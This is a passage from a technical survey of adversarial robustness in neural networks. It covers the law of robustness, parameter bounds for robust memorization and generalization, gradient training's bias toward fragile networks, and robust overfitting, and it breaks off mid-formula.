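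Large weights can cancel one another out, so Shmalo counts the functions a network can compute rather than its parameter values. Each ReLU bends the function along a hyperplane. If two neurons bend it along the same hyperplane with weights of 1,000,001 and $-1{,}000{,}000$, one neuron with a weight of 1 can replace both. Bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, because most points on one hyperplane are not on the other. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a slope of at most $L$ on either side of a bend, so the slope can change by at most $2L$ there. Once neurons that share a hyperplane are merged, this bound limits every remaining weight, however large the original weights were, so the counting argument works again.

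The argument does not work for smooth activations. Two smooth neurons with nearly identical inputs and very large weights of opposite sign can combine into a slowly varying function that no pair with moderate weights can reproduce. The conjecture is still open for most general activations, and the version without a logarithm is still open for ReLU networks.

### Data without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere or cube. It also holds for some curved surfaces, with the surface's own dimension in place of $d$. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, which could represent images with one cluster per class. No one knows whether real images satisfy even this weaker condition. Gilmer and colleagues' measurements suggest that a sphere is a poor model of handwritten digits.

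Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the assumption for data within a ball of radius 1. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then loses its factor of $\sqrt d$ and falls to about $\epsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, so the law no longer rules out a stable fit once $p$ is about $n$. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers had robustly fitted CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with about a million parameters. That is about 20 parameters per image, far fewer than the 3,072 that the original law would imply if $d$ were the number of colour values in an image.

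They present this bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights. But the conjecture counts neurons, and each neuron has about $d$ parameters, so their bound is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

They also proved a second bound, of about $\epsilon n^{1/d}$, that holds for models of any size. As the number of examples in a ball grows, some must lie close together, and if their noisy labels differ, any function that fits them must be steep. With 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 245 in two dimensions but only 2.1 in fifteen and 1.01 in 784, so the bound matters mainly for low-dimensional data.

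*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extended the law to distributions less concentrated than isoperimetry requires. For these, the probability that a stable function differs from its average by at least $t$ falls like $e^{-t}$ instead of $e^{-t^2}$. Examples include inputs whose coordinates independently follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. The original rate still holds if the model has at most about 61 parameters per training example, after counting a logarithmic factor and a term for the desired confidence.

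Larger models have a weaker bound, of about $n\sqrt d/p$, which Bubeck and Sellke had already noted for this kind of data. A stable fit may then need only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters instead of $nd$. For images with 200,000 values, that is about 450 parameters per image instead of 200,000, ignoring constants. Peter proved that this weakening of the bound is unavoidable for some distributions when models are sufficiently large, so a better proof could not remove it in general.

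### Classifiers with discrete outputs

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier, which outputs a label rather than a number. A network usually computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant 1,000 times larger without changing any of the network's answers or the perturbations that fool it.

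von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They consider a finite set of $N$ classifiers and suppose that even the best one has some error on the full distribution. If a classifier's training error is lower than this by a fixed margin, its class stability is, up to constants, at most the larger of

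$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{nd}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

Since $\ln N$ is roughly the number of parameters, high stability again seems to require about $nd$ of them.

For a single isoperimetric distribution, this result does not really show a benefit from size. The signed distance to a classifier's boundary has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it is nearly constant under such a distribution. A classifier that often uses both labels is therefore limited to a class stability of about $1/\sqrt d$, however many parameters it has. The law is more informative for mixtures with well-separated clusters, and von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures.

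Networks with continuously adjustable parameters required a different measure of stability. This measure is the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant, so rescaling the score does not change it. The ratio is never larger than the class stability but can be much smaller, so a low ratio does not prove that the decision boundary is close to the data.

They also trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All of the networks compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate class stability, they attacked each input with increasing strength until the network's answer changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, and in the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks it followed the same pattern as test accuracy. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose neurons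 could output only two values, so the effect does not depend on smooth scores.

These results support the view that larger networks are more stable, even without adversarial training. But they do not test whether $nd$ parameters are necessary, and the fully connected networks were only about 50% accurate on new CIFAR-10 images. The average distance to the boundary can also be large even when many inputs are fragile. If half of the inputs are at distance 2 from the boundary and the rest are almost on it, the average is about 1, but an attacker limited to tiny perturbations can still fool the classifier on half of the inputs.

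### Noisy labels and steep slopes

The law applies only to models that fit label noise. Without noise, the correct labelling rule might be stable and need few parameters. How many parameters a model needs to robustly fit well-separated data is a separate question. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of labels of $+1$ and $-1$ were flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ would be about 0.13. The margin $\epsilon$ cannot be larger than $\sigma^2$, so the law would require about an eighth as many parameters as for completely random labels. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat hard images as noise too, but their theorem does not cover that kind of noise.

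A model can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping helped adversarial training. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small network has to satisfy almost the same bound, which improves only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

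Even where the law applies, it constrains the Lipschitz constant and does not directly limit robust error. The Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, including places where inputs almost never occur. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average squared slope, because nearly all of the change happens close to the training points. Such a function can have a large Lipschitz constant and still give stable answers on most new inputs, so a small network could have the large constant that the law predicts without having a high robust error.

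Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connected the gap between robust training and test loss to the Lipschitz constant, but its general bound is again of order $n^{1/d}$. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it does not show that small networks must have high robust error.

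The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a model with $nd$ parameters can still be fragile. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-workers (2023) in which random-feature models were fragile at every size.

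## How many parameters robust fitting and robust generalization take

The law of robustness applies only when there is label noise, but even without it, a network may need extra parameters to resist attacks on well-separated classes. The number depends heavily on whether the network must be robust only around its training examples or also around new inputs.

### The robustness ratio

Robust memorization means fitting every training example and giving the same label throughout a ball around it. The balls around two differently labelled examples must not overlap, so their radius has to be less than half the smallest distance between such examples. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) therefore uses the robustness ratio $\rho$, the protected radius divided by that half-distance. If the closest differently labelled examples are 2 apart and the balls have radius 0.3, then $\rho =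 0.3$. Only the ratio matters, because a network can offset any rescaling of the data by adjusting its first-layer weights.

At $\rho = 0$ the task is ordinary memorization. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2021 that, up to logarithmic factors, about $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough to fit any $N$ distinct examples, and the VC dimension of ReLU networks rules out anything smaller. Networks can use far fewer parameters than the traditional one per example only because each weight stores many digits. Since 10,000 arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain 10,000 bits, a network with 100 parameters has to store about 100 bits in each.

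Such a network also has to be deep and narrow. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that, for inputs of fixed dimension that are not extremely close together, width times depth must be about $\sqrt N$, up to logarithms. With 10,000 examples, a network 10 neurons wide and 10 layers deep has about 1,000 weights, while one 100 neurons wide and a few layers deep has at least 10,000.

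### How the cost grows with the protected radius

Kim and colleagues proved how many parameters are enough to robustly memorize any $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions under $\ell_2$ perturbations. Apart from constants, logarithms and about $d$ weights that read the input, the number is:

- $\sqrt N$ if $\rho$ is at most $1/(5N\sqrt d)$
- $N d^{1/4} \rho^{1/2}$ if $\rho$ is between that value and $1/(5\sqrt d)$, provided that the network may be wrong on a tiny share of each ball
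- $N d^2 \rho^4$ for larger ratios, which approaches $Nd^2$ as $\rho$ approaches 1.

They also proved that some datasets require at least a constant times

$$\big(\rho^2 \min(N,d) + 1\big)\,d \;+\; \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\, \sqrt d\right)\sqrt N.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Robustness ratio | Parameters some datasets need | Parameters that are always enough | Same, by earlier constructions |
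|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 420 (with tiny errors) | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 3,300 (with tiny errors) | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 810,000 | 7.3 million |
| 0.9 | 8,400 | 66 million | 100 million |

Robustness requires no extra parameters in the first row, but the protection there is almost worthless because the result only covers ratios up to 0.000002. At those ratios, the balls are at least 500,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes would allow.

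Kim and colleagues measure the tiny errors in the next two rows by picking a random point in each ball, whereas an attacker would look for the points where the network is wrong. A network could therefore pass their test at every example and still have a robust error of 100%. The errors arise because the construction divides space into cells and gives each cell a label. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one label to another at a cell boundary, and its output is unreliable in a thin band there. Neurons that switch abruptly at a threshold would remove the errors. For ReLU networks that must be right everywhere in each ball, the best guarantee at these ratios is still the earlier one of about $N$ parameters.

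### Why the first layer must be wide

The factor $\rho^2 \min(N,d)$ in the lower bound is a minimum width for the first hidden layer. Kim and colleagues derive it from a dataset of $d+1$ examples. One is the origin, with label 2. The others are the $d$ unit vectors with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, all with label 1. Examples with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, so each ball has radius $\rho/2$.

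1. A first layer with $m$ neurons computes $m$ weighted sums of the input. If $m < d$, some directions leave all of these sums unchanged, and they form a subspace of at least $d - m$ dimensions. The network cannot distinguish two inputs whose difference lies in this subspace.
2. Take any point in the ball around a unit vector and subtract any point in the ball around the origin. The possible differences fill a ball of radius $\rho$ around the unit vector. The subspace must not enter this ball, so every unit vector has to be at least $\rho$ from it.
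3. The squared distances from the $d$ unit vectors to a subspace of $d-m$ dimensions always add up to $m$. At least one unit vector is therefore within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of it.

Together these give $\rho \le \sqrt{m/d}$, or $m \ge \rho^2 d$. With $d = 100$, one neuron that adds up all the coordinates fits the data and allows a ratio of 0.1. A ratio of 0.5 takes at least 25 neurons, and 25 are enough if each adds up a separate group of four coordinates. Every first-layer neuron has $d$ weights, so the layer needs about $\rho^2 d^2$ parameters.

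Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the required width of the first layer jumps to $d$ neurons as soon as $\rho$ exceeds 1/2. If the layer has fewer, there is a direction in which moving the input doesn't change the layer's output. A vector in this direction can be scaled so that its largest coordinate in absolute value is 1. Half of that vector differs from the standard unit vector for that coordinate by at most 1/2 in every coordinate, so it lies inside the forbidden ball.

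The same width appears in the upper bound, where it is enough to keep the balls apart. A suitable projection from $d$ dimensions to $m$ shrinks the distances between examples to roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$ of their original size but does not enlarge the balls. The balls stay apart as long as $\rho$ is at most $0.4\sqrt{m/d}$, so $m$ can be as small as about $6\rho^2 d$, provided that is at least of order $\log N$. The rest of the network then works in $m$ dimensions.

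The last term of the lower bound comes from the VC dimension. Protecting two examples with large balls can force the network to label many other points correctly. Suppose each of the first $k$ unit vectors has an arbitrary label of $+1$ or $-1$. Let $s$ be the point whose first $k$ coordinates are those labels, with zeros elsewhere, and let the training examples be $s$ with label $+1$ and $-s$ with label $-1$. These two examples are $2\sqrt k$ apart, and each of the $k$ unit vectors is only $\sqrt{k-1}$ from the example that shares its label. At $\rho = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the ball around each example is large enough to contain the unit vectors with the same label. A network that can robustly memorize any two examples can therefore label five points in every possible way, and one that can robustly memorize any $N$ examples can do the same for $5N/2$ points.

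### Where the bounds still differ

The necessary and sufficient numbers of parameters agree only in the smallest range of $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$ in the table, they differ by a factor of almost 8,000. The gap comes from the number of layers, because the construction stacks about $N$ layers of width $\rho^2 d$, while the lower bound includes the weights of only one such layer. Nobody has shown that the other layers are necessary. The required width is known up to logarithmic factors whenever $N$ exceeds $d$.

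Some of the difference depends on whether one counts weights equal to zero. The figures above include them, as a computer would when storing full matrices. Counting only nonzero weights lowers the upper bound for large ratios to about $Nd\rho^2$, which is 810,000 at $\rho = 0.9$. But it also removes the width term from the lower bound, which falls to about 230.

*Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) gives one of the earlier constructions, a network that works under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations for every ratio $\rho$ below 1. For each example, the network computes a function that equals the example's label (a positive whole number) throughout the protected box. Outside the box, the function falls steeply enough to reach zero before any box with a different label. The network outputs the largest of these functions' values. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the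 gap between boxes with different labels closes, so the slopes and some of the weights grow without limit.

This network has $(N-1)(12d+5)+2$ nonzero parameters in $2N+1$ layers. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it has about 1.8 billion parameters and 100,001 layers. Wu and colleagues noted that networks with about a million parameters had already fitted those images robustly, so the images are much easier than the worst case. Kim and colleagues' constructions cover $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only for ratios below $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

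In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) proved that a width of about $\log N$ is enough for robust memorization at $\ell_2$ ratios up to about $1/\sqrt d$. Kim and colleagues calculated that the resulting networks have about $N$ parameters. If the width is fixed at some $k$ below $d$, the ratio a network can guarantee must shrink at least as fast as $N^{-2/k}$. The smallest ordinary memorizers are 12 neurons wide, so they cannot keep a constant ratio as the dataset grows. However, the proof of this limit has a very large constant, and at width 12 it rules out nothing until $N$ is above $10^{22}$.

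### From training examples to new inputs

These networks only have to be right near their training examples. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) fitted $N$ training examples robustly with about $Nd$ nonzero weights, for ratios below 1/2. They also proved that for low robust error on the whole distribution, the number of parameters may have to grow exponentially with $d$, even if a linear classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

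Their proof places inputs on a grid. In a small version, each input has 101 coordinates. Each of the first 100 is either 1/2 or 1, which gives $2^{100}$ grid positions, each with one input and an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is very slightly above 1/2 if the label is $+1$ and very slightly below if it is $-1$, so a classifier can label every clean input correctly using only this coordinate.

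An attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2, so that only the grid position indicates the label. Any two positions differ by 1/2 in some coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a radius below 1/4 cannot make one look like another. A robust classifier therefore exists, but it has to encode the label of every position.

A counting argument gives a minimum size for that classifier. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to label the grid. A network with a fixed layout and $P$ weights of 32 bits can compute at most $2^{32P}$ different functions. If each function may be wrong at up to 10% of the positions, it is accurate enough for about $2^{0.47 \times 2^{100}}$ labellings. Covering every labelling therefore takes at least $2^{0.53 \times 2^{100}}$ functions, so $P$ must be at least $2 \times 10^{28}$. By contrast, robustly fitting a million examples from this grid takes about 100 million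 weights, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Li and colleagues use the VC dimension instead, so their theorem also covers networks with weights of unlimited precision and any layout, but the exponent in their bound is one sixth as large. Ignoring constants, the bound is only about 100,000 parameters for 100 grid coordinates, but $10^{154}$ for 3,072. It holds for every attack radius, however small, because the last coordinate can be as close to 1/2 as necessary. The theorem also covers any other family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

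The grid closely resembles Nakkiran's second task, but uses grid positions instead of random bit strings. In both tasks, an easy feature reveals the label. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that ordinary training favours easily fitted features over complex robust ones, so robustness on new inputs may be low when perturbed data are harder to fit than clean data.

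Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than the training algorithm, causes the low robust accuracy of real networks on new images. The grid is weak support for this, because a lack of data explains failure on it as well as a lack of size does. A million examples give the labels of only a million of its $10^{30}$ positions, and if the labels are random, even a network of unlimited size can only guess the rest. A larger network would help only with exponentially more data.

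### Worst-case labels and natural images

The exponential bound implies that some labelling of the grid requires a huge network. Nearly all labellings do, but nearly all are also patternless, unlike the labels of photographs. If the only assumption is that the classes are separated, Li and colleagues' bounds require exponentially large networks even for ordinary accuracy. Real networks classify photographs accurately at moderate sizes, so photographs must have some structure beyond separation. The same structure might also allow networks of moderate size to be robust. People recognise slightly perturbed photographs with a brain that has nowhere near $10^{154}$ connections, which suggests that it does.

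One candidate is low intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 10 independent directions. They proved that for data on a smooth surface of $k$ dimensions, the network size needed for zero robust error is exponential in roughly $k \log d$ instead of $d$. This guarantee covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and a typical pixel attack leaves it. Low dimension also reduces the exponent without removing it, because they proved a lower bound that is exponential in $k$.

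These bounds are too loose to be useful for real digits. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST at radius 0.3. With $k = 10$ and $d = 784$, the lower bound at that radius is less than one parameter, and the upper bound is at least $10^{21}$, even without the logarithmic factor in its exponent. The network that resisted most of these attacks had roughly 3 million parameters, by Bubeck and Sellke's estimate.

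The parameter count need not be exponential if a modest number of prototypes represents the data. Suppose that every input, seen or unseen, is within $r$ of a prototype with the same label, and that differently labelled prototypes are more than $2(r+\mu)$ apart. Yu and colleagues' construction, applied to the prototypes with a protected radius of $r + \mu$, then resists every attack of radius $\mu$ on every input. With 10,000 prototypes for MNIST, it has about 94 million nonzero parameters. Low dimension helps only if it keeps the number of prototypes small. A surface with 10 dimensions and 10 distinguishable steps along each could still need 10 billion prototypes.

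Even when covering the data would take a vast number of prototypes, a network can avoid exponential size if a simple robust rule separates the classes. For example, covering either of Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres in 500 dimensions would take exponentially many small balls, but the length of the input is enough to classify it robustly. A ReLU network can approximate the square of each coordinate with a few neurons, so the size needed grows only slightly faster than the number of coordinates. Egosi and colleagues use the same technique to measure distances. No one knows whether photographs have a comparably compact robust rule.

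## The view that training methods are at fault

The fourth explanation is that present training methods fail to find a compact robust classifier even when one exists. The clearest evidence comes from tasks where ordinary training produces a fragile network despite sufficient data, computation and network size.

### Large margins that protect nothing

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on points that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In a simple example, there are 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions. Each point $x_j$ has one coordinate equal to 100 and zeros elsewhere, half of the labels are $+1$ and half are $-1$. Two networks with one neuron per point both fit these labels exactly:

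- In network A, the neuron for $x_j$ outputs $\max(0,\; x_j \cdot x/5{,}000 - 1)$.
- In network B, it outputs $\max(0,\; x_j \cdot x/10{,}000)$.

Each network multiplies its neurons' outputs by the labels and adds the results. In network A, the threshold of 1 keeps the other neurons switched off near $x_i$, and no perturbation shorter than 50 changes the answer. In network B, the other neurons are exactly on the point of switching on. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite class, a perturbation of length 2.8. Each of those neurons then outputs only 0.0004, but together they output 2, which changes the network's answer from $+1$ to $-1$.

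Ordinary training favours networks like B. The usual loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights keep growing after the network has fitted every label, and only their direction settles down. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed that this direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

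Training thus looks for small parameters that still give every example an output of at least 1, which is called maximizing the margin in parameter space. For a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples, but for a two-layer network it may not. Network B does better than A on this criterion because it has smaller weights and no thresholds, but A is robust because of its thresholds.

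Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the KKT conditions is fragile if the training examples are few enough and nearly perpendicular. The conditions make each neuron's weights a combination of training inputs. The coefficients are nonnegative for inputs from the class that the neuron pushes the output toward, and nonpositive for the others. Moving a $+1$ input in the direction of $-\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore weakens the neurons that push the output toward $+1$ and strengthens those that push it toward $-1$. With $m$ examples, a move of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to change the classification, while a robust network for the same data resists perturbations of length about $\sqrt d$.

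This result holds for any width and any starting weights, if training fits the data. The perturbation depends only on the data, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer network that training might produce. That would help explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples also fooled networks with other designs.

The theorem covers only training examples, and for random points it allows only about $\sqrt d$ of them. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, which is about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points were on the margin, and one small perturbation still changed the answer at every one of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

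### Clusters and averaged features

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and every input in a cluster has the same label. The training set only has to be large enough that it is likely to include inputs from every cluster. They proved that gradient training then reaches a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but that a single perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools the network on almost all of them.

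Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$, the centres are exactly perpendicular and the clusters are very tight. Three simple classifiers get every cluster right:

| Classifier | Perturbation needed to change its answer |
|---|---|
| Linear, with the sum of all centres times their labels as weights | 10 |
| ReLU network with one thresholded neuron per cluster | 50 |
| Label of the nearest training example | About 71 |

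The linear classifier responds to changes in all 100 cluster directions, so an attacker can combine many small changes. The robust network responds to only one direction near any given input. Frei and colleagues showed that trained ReLU networks, although nonlinear, are sensitive in all $k$ directions, like the linear classifier.

A shortage of data, computation or neurons cannot explain this failure. The nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when given the same examples and needs hardly any computation, and a robust network needs only $k$ neurons.

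In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent step by step on similar data, starting from small random weights. Each neuron's weights became a nearly even average of cluster centres, as Min and Vidal had conjectured. When they trained the network to predict each point's cluster rather than its class, it learned the centres separately. Combining its outputs into the original two classes gave a classifier that resisted perturbations of length about $\sqrt d$. Finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because this remedy adds information without changing the algorithm, the lack of robustness is partly due to the coarse labels.

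These theorems are strong evidence that ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when one is easily available. They are weaker evidence about the cost of robustness, because they do not cover adversarial training, which penalizes this kind of fragility. The effect depends on having many clusters. With only a few, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is of the same order as $\sqrt d$, and the trained network is about as robust as possible.

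### Networks that are fragile before training

Networks with random weights already have adversarial examples. An untrained network has no correct answers, so an adversarial example here means a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any input $x$, following the gradient over a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, changes the output's sign, where $d$ is the input dimension.

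Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for random two-layer networks of almost any width below exponential in the input dimension $d$. For a wide ReLU network and an input of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, the output and its gradient both have a typical size of about 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length 1, or 1% of the input's length, would bring the output to zero. It nearly does, because the step changes each neuron's input by only about 0.01, compared with a typical input of about 1, so few neurons switch on or off. This confirms Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument for random networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more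 activation functions.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved the same for any fixed number of layers, as long as the widest layer is not exponentially wider than the narrowest. Their proof divides the network at its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than all those before them. A bottleneck limits how many dimensions a small ball of inputs can occupy in later layers, which lets them show that the gradient barely changes anywhere in the ball.

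Within these limits, no choice of width or depth makes a random network robust, so any robustness has to come from training. Extreme depth does remove the adversarial examples, because a random network whose number of layers grows like a power of $d$ gives nearly the same output for every input. This stability is useless, since the network cannot distinguish between inputs.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be fragile for the same reason as random ones. Daniely and Schacham give a little evidence that adversarial examples lie at similar distances in both. They trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd digits from even ones, scaling each MNIST image vector to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units.

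### Models with the same size and different robustness

A model large enough to satisfy the law of robustness can still be fragile. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) found that whether such a model is robust depends on its type. The paper measured sensitivity, which is the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input. If the sensitivity is 10, a perturbation of 1% of the input's length can change the output by about 0.1.

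Their first model, a random features model, is a two-layer network in which the first layer stays random and training adjusts only the output weights. For $N$ examples with noisy labels, they proved that the sensitivity is at least of order $N^{1/6}$, however many neurons the model has. That is about 10 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The law's own lower bound, $\sqrt{Nd/p}$ for $p$ parameters, falls towards zero as the model grows, so the law does not rule out a robust model, but training does not produce one. The proof requires that $N$ grow more slowly than about $d^{3/2}$ and that the activation function have a nonzero average slope, as $\tanh$ does.

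The second model is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, which replaces a two-layer network with its linear approximation around the random starting weights. Very wide networks can behave almost like this approximation during training. With an even activation function such as $z^2$, which treats $z$ and $-z$ alike, and at least about as many neurons as examples, the sensitivity is at most about $\sqrt{Nd/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor. About $Nd$ parameters are then enough for robustness, the number the law requires. In experiments on artificial data, the sensitivity of NTK models with $z^2$ kept falling as the models grew, while with $\tanh$ it levelled off about ten times higher. The difference also appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

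This comparison shows that a model's design can determine whether extra parameters help. However, the robust NTK model may not be a useful classifier. With an even activation, it gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, under which a function this stable gives nearly the same output for most new inputs, even if it fits its training labels.

### Feature compression

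Another explanation for adversarial examples is the way networks discard information. *Trust but Verify* (2019) points out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs, and argues that a small change to the pixels can therefore move the compressed representation into another class's region. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed this argument into a matrix analysis in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks*. They found that a network's robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt d$ of the best classifier's, and reported that their theory closely matched the behavior of trained networks, including some for ImageNet.

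A simple example shows how a factor like this can arise. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A classifier that adds up all the coordinates resists any perturbation shorter than 100, but one that uses a single coordinate can be fooled by a perturbation of length 1. Both are perfectly accurate on clean inputs, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the more robust one.

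In a 2026 paper from the University of Iowa, Lu argues that fragility does not come only from non-robust features in the data, because a trained network effectively uses only a small subset of the meaningful features. The trained network in the cluster tasks has nearly the opposite problem. It is fragile because it combines too many directions. Compression can also be harmless, since the length of an input is a single number and still robustly separates Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres. Compression is one way training can go wrong, but the title of Lu's paper overstates the case by calling it the root cause.

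### Training for too long

In some settings, standard training finds a robust solution and then loses it. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied wide networks in the NTK regime that predict a number from noisy data. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, attack radius $r$ and a target function of smoothness $s$, the lowest adversarial risk (squared error under attack) that any method can guarantee is, up to constants,

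$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

If $s = d = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, both terms are 0.01 at 1,000 examples. Standard training can reach this rate if it stops early, but if it continues until the network fits the noise, the adversarial risk grows without limit. The same problem occurs in a method designed to fit noisy labels harmlessly with very narrow spikes. Ordinary inputs rarely land on a spike, so the average error still goes to zero, but an attacker can move inputs onto the spikes.

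Adversarial training of image networks has a similar problem in robust overfitting, where robust error on new images rises late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured it under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on four datasets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes:

| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
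|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The usual remedy is early stopping, which uses the version of the network saved when robust error on held-out images was lowest. This change accounted for most of the apparent progress in training methods at the time. TRADES, a method that explicitly balances clean and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, but when Rice and colleagues reran it, its error rose to 50.6% by the end of training. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2%. The lowest errors are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the stopping point.

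They also tried penalising large weights, masking parts of images, and blending pairs of images and their labels. None of these worked better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied greatly between passes through the data. Changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to particular training images. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks with six robust training methods and counted the images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust point. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10. In their theoretical model, a network that cannot represent the robust features of such images memorizes their noise instead, and this noise eventually overwhelms what the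 network has learned from the other images.

This also explains the mixed results of adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from a robust teacher network's probabilities instead of fixed labels. A teacher that gives uncertain predictions on the difficult images discourages memorization, while a confident teacher encourages it, even if that teacher is very robust. Lee and Chung therefore recommend choosing teachers by their uncertainty on these images.

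Their counts support Nakkiran's explanation as well as this one, since larger networks failed on far fewer images. But a small network may have the capacity to learn an image even if six existing methods failed to teach it, so a better method might still reduce the count.

Overfitting can also be harmless. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their data, one patch contains a signal of length $\mu$ that determines the label, and the rest contain noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of examples, adversarial training fits the training set almost perfectly and still gives a low robust error on new inputs. Their bound on this error has the form

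$$e^{-a(1-\tau/\mu)^2},$$

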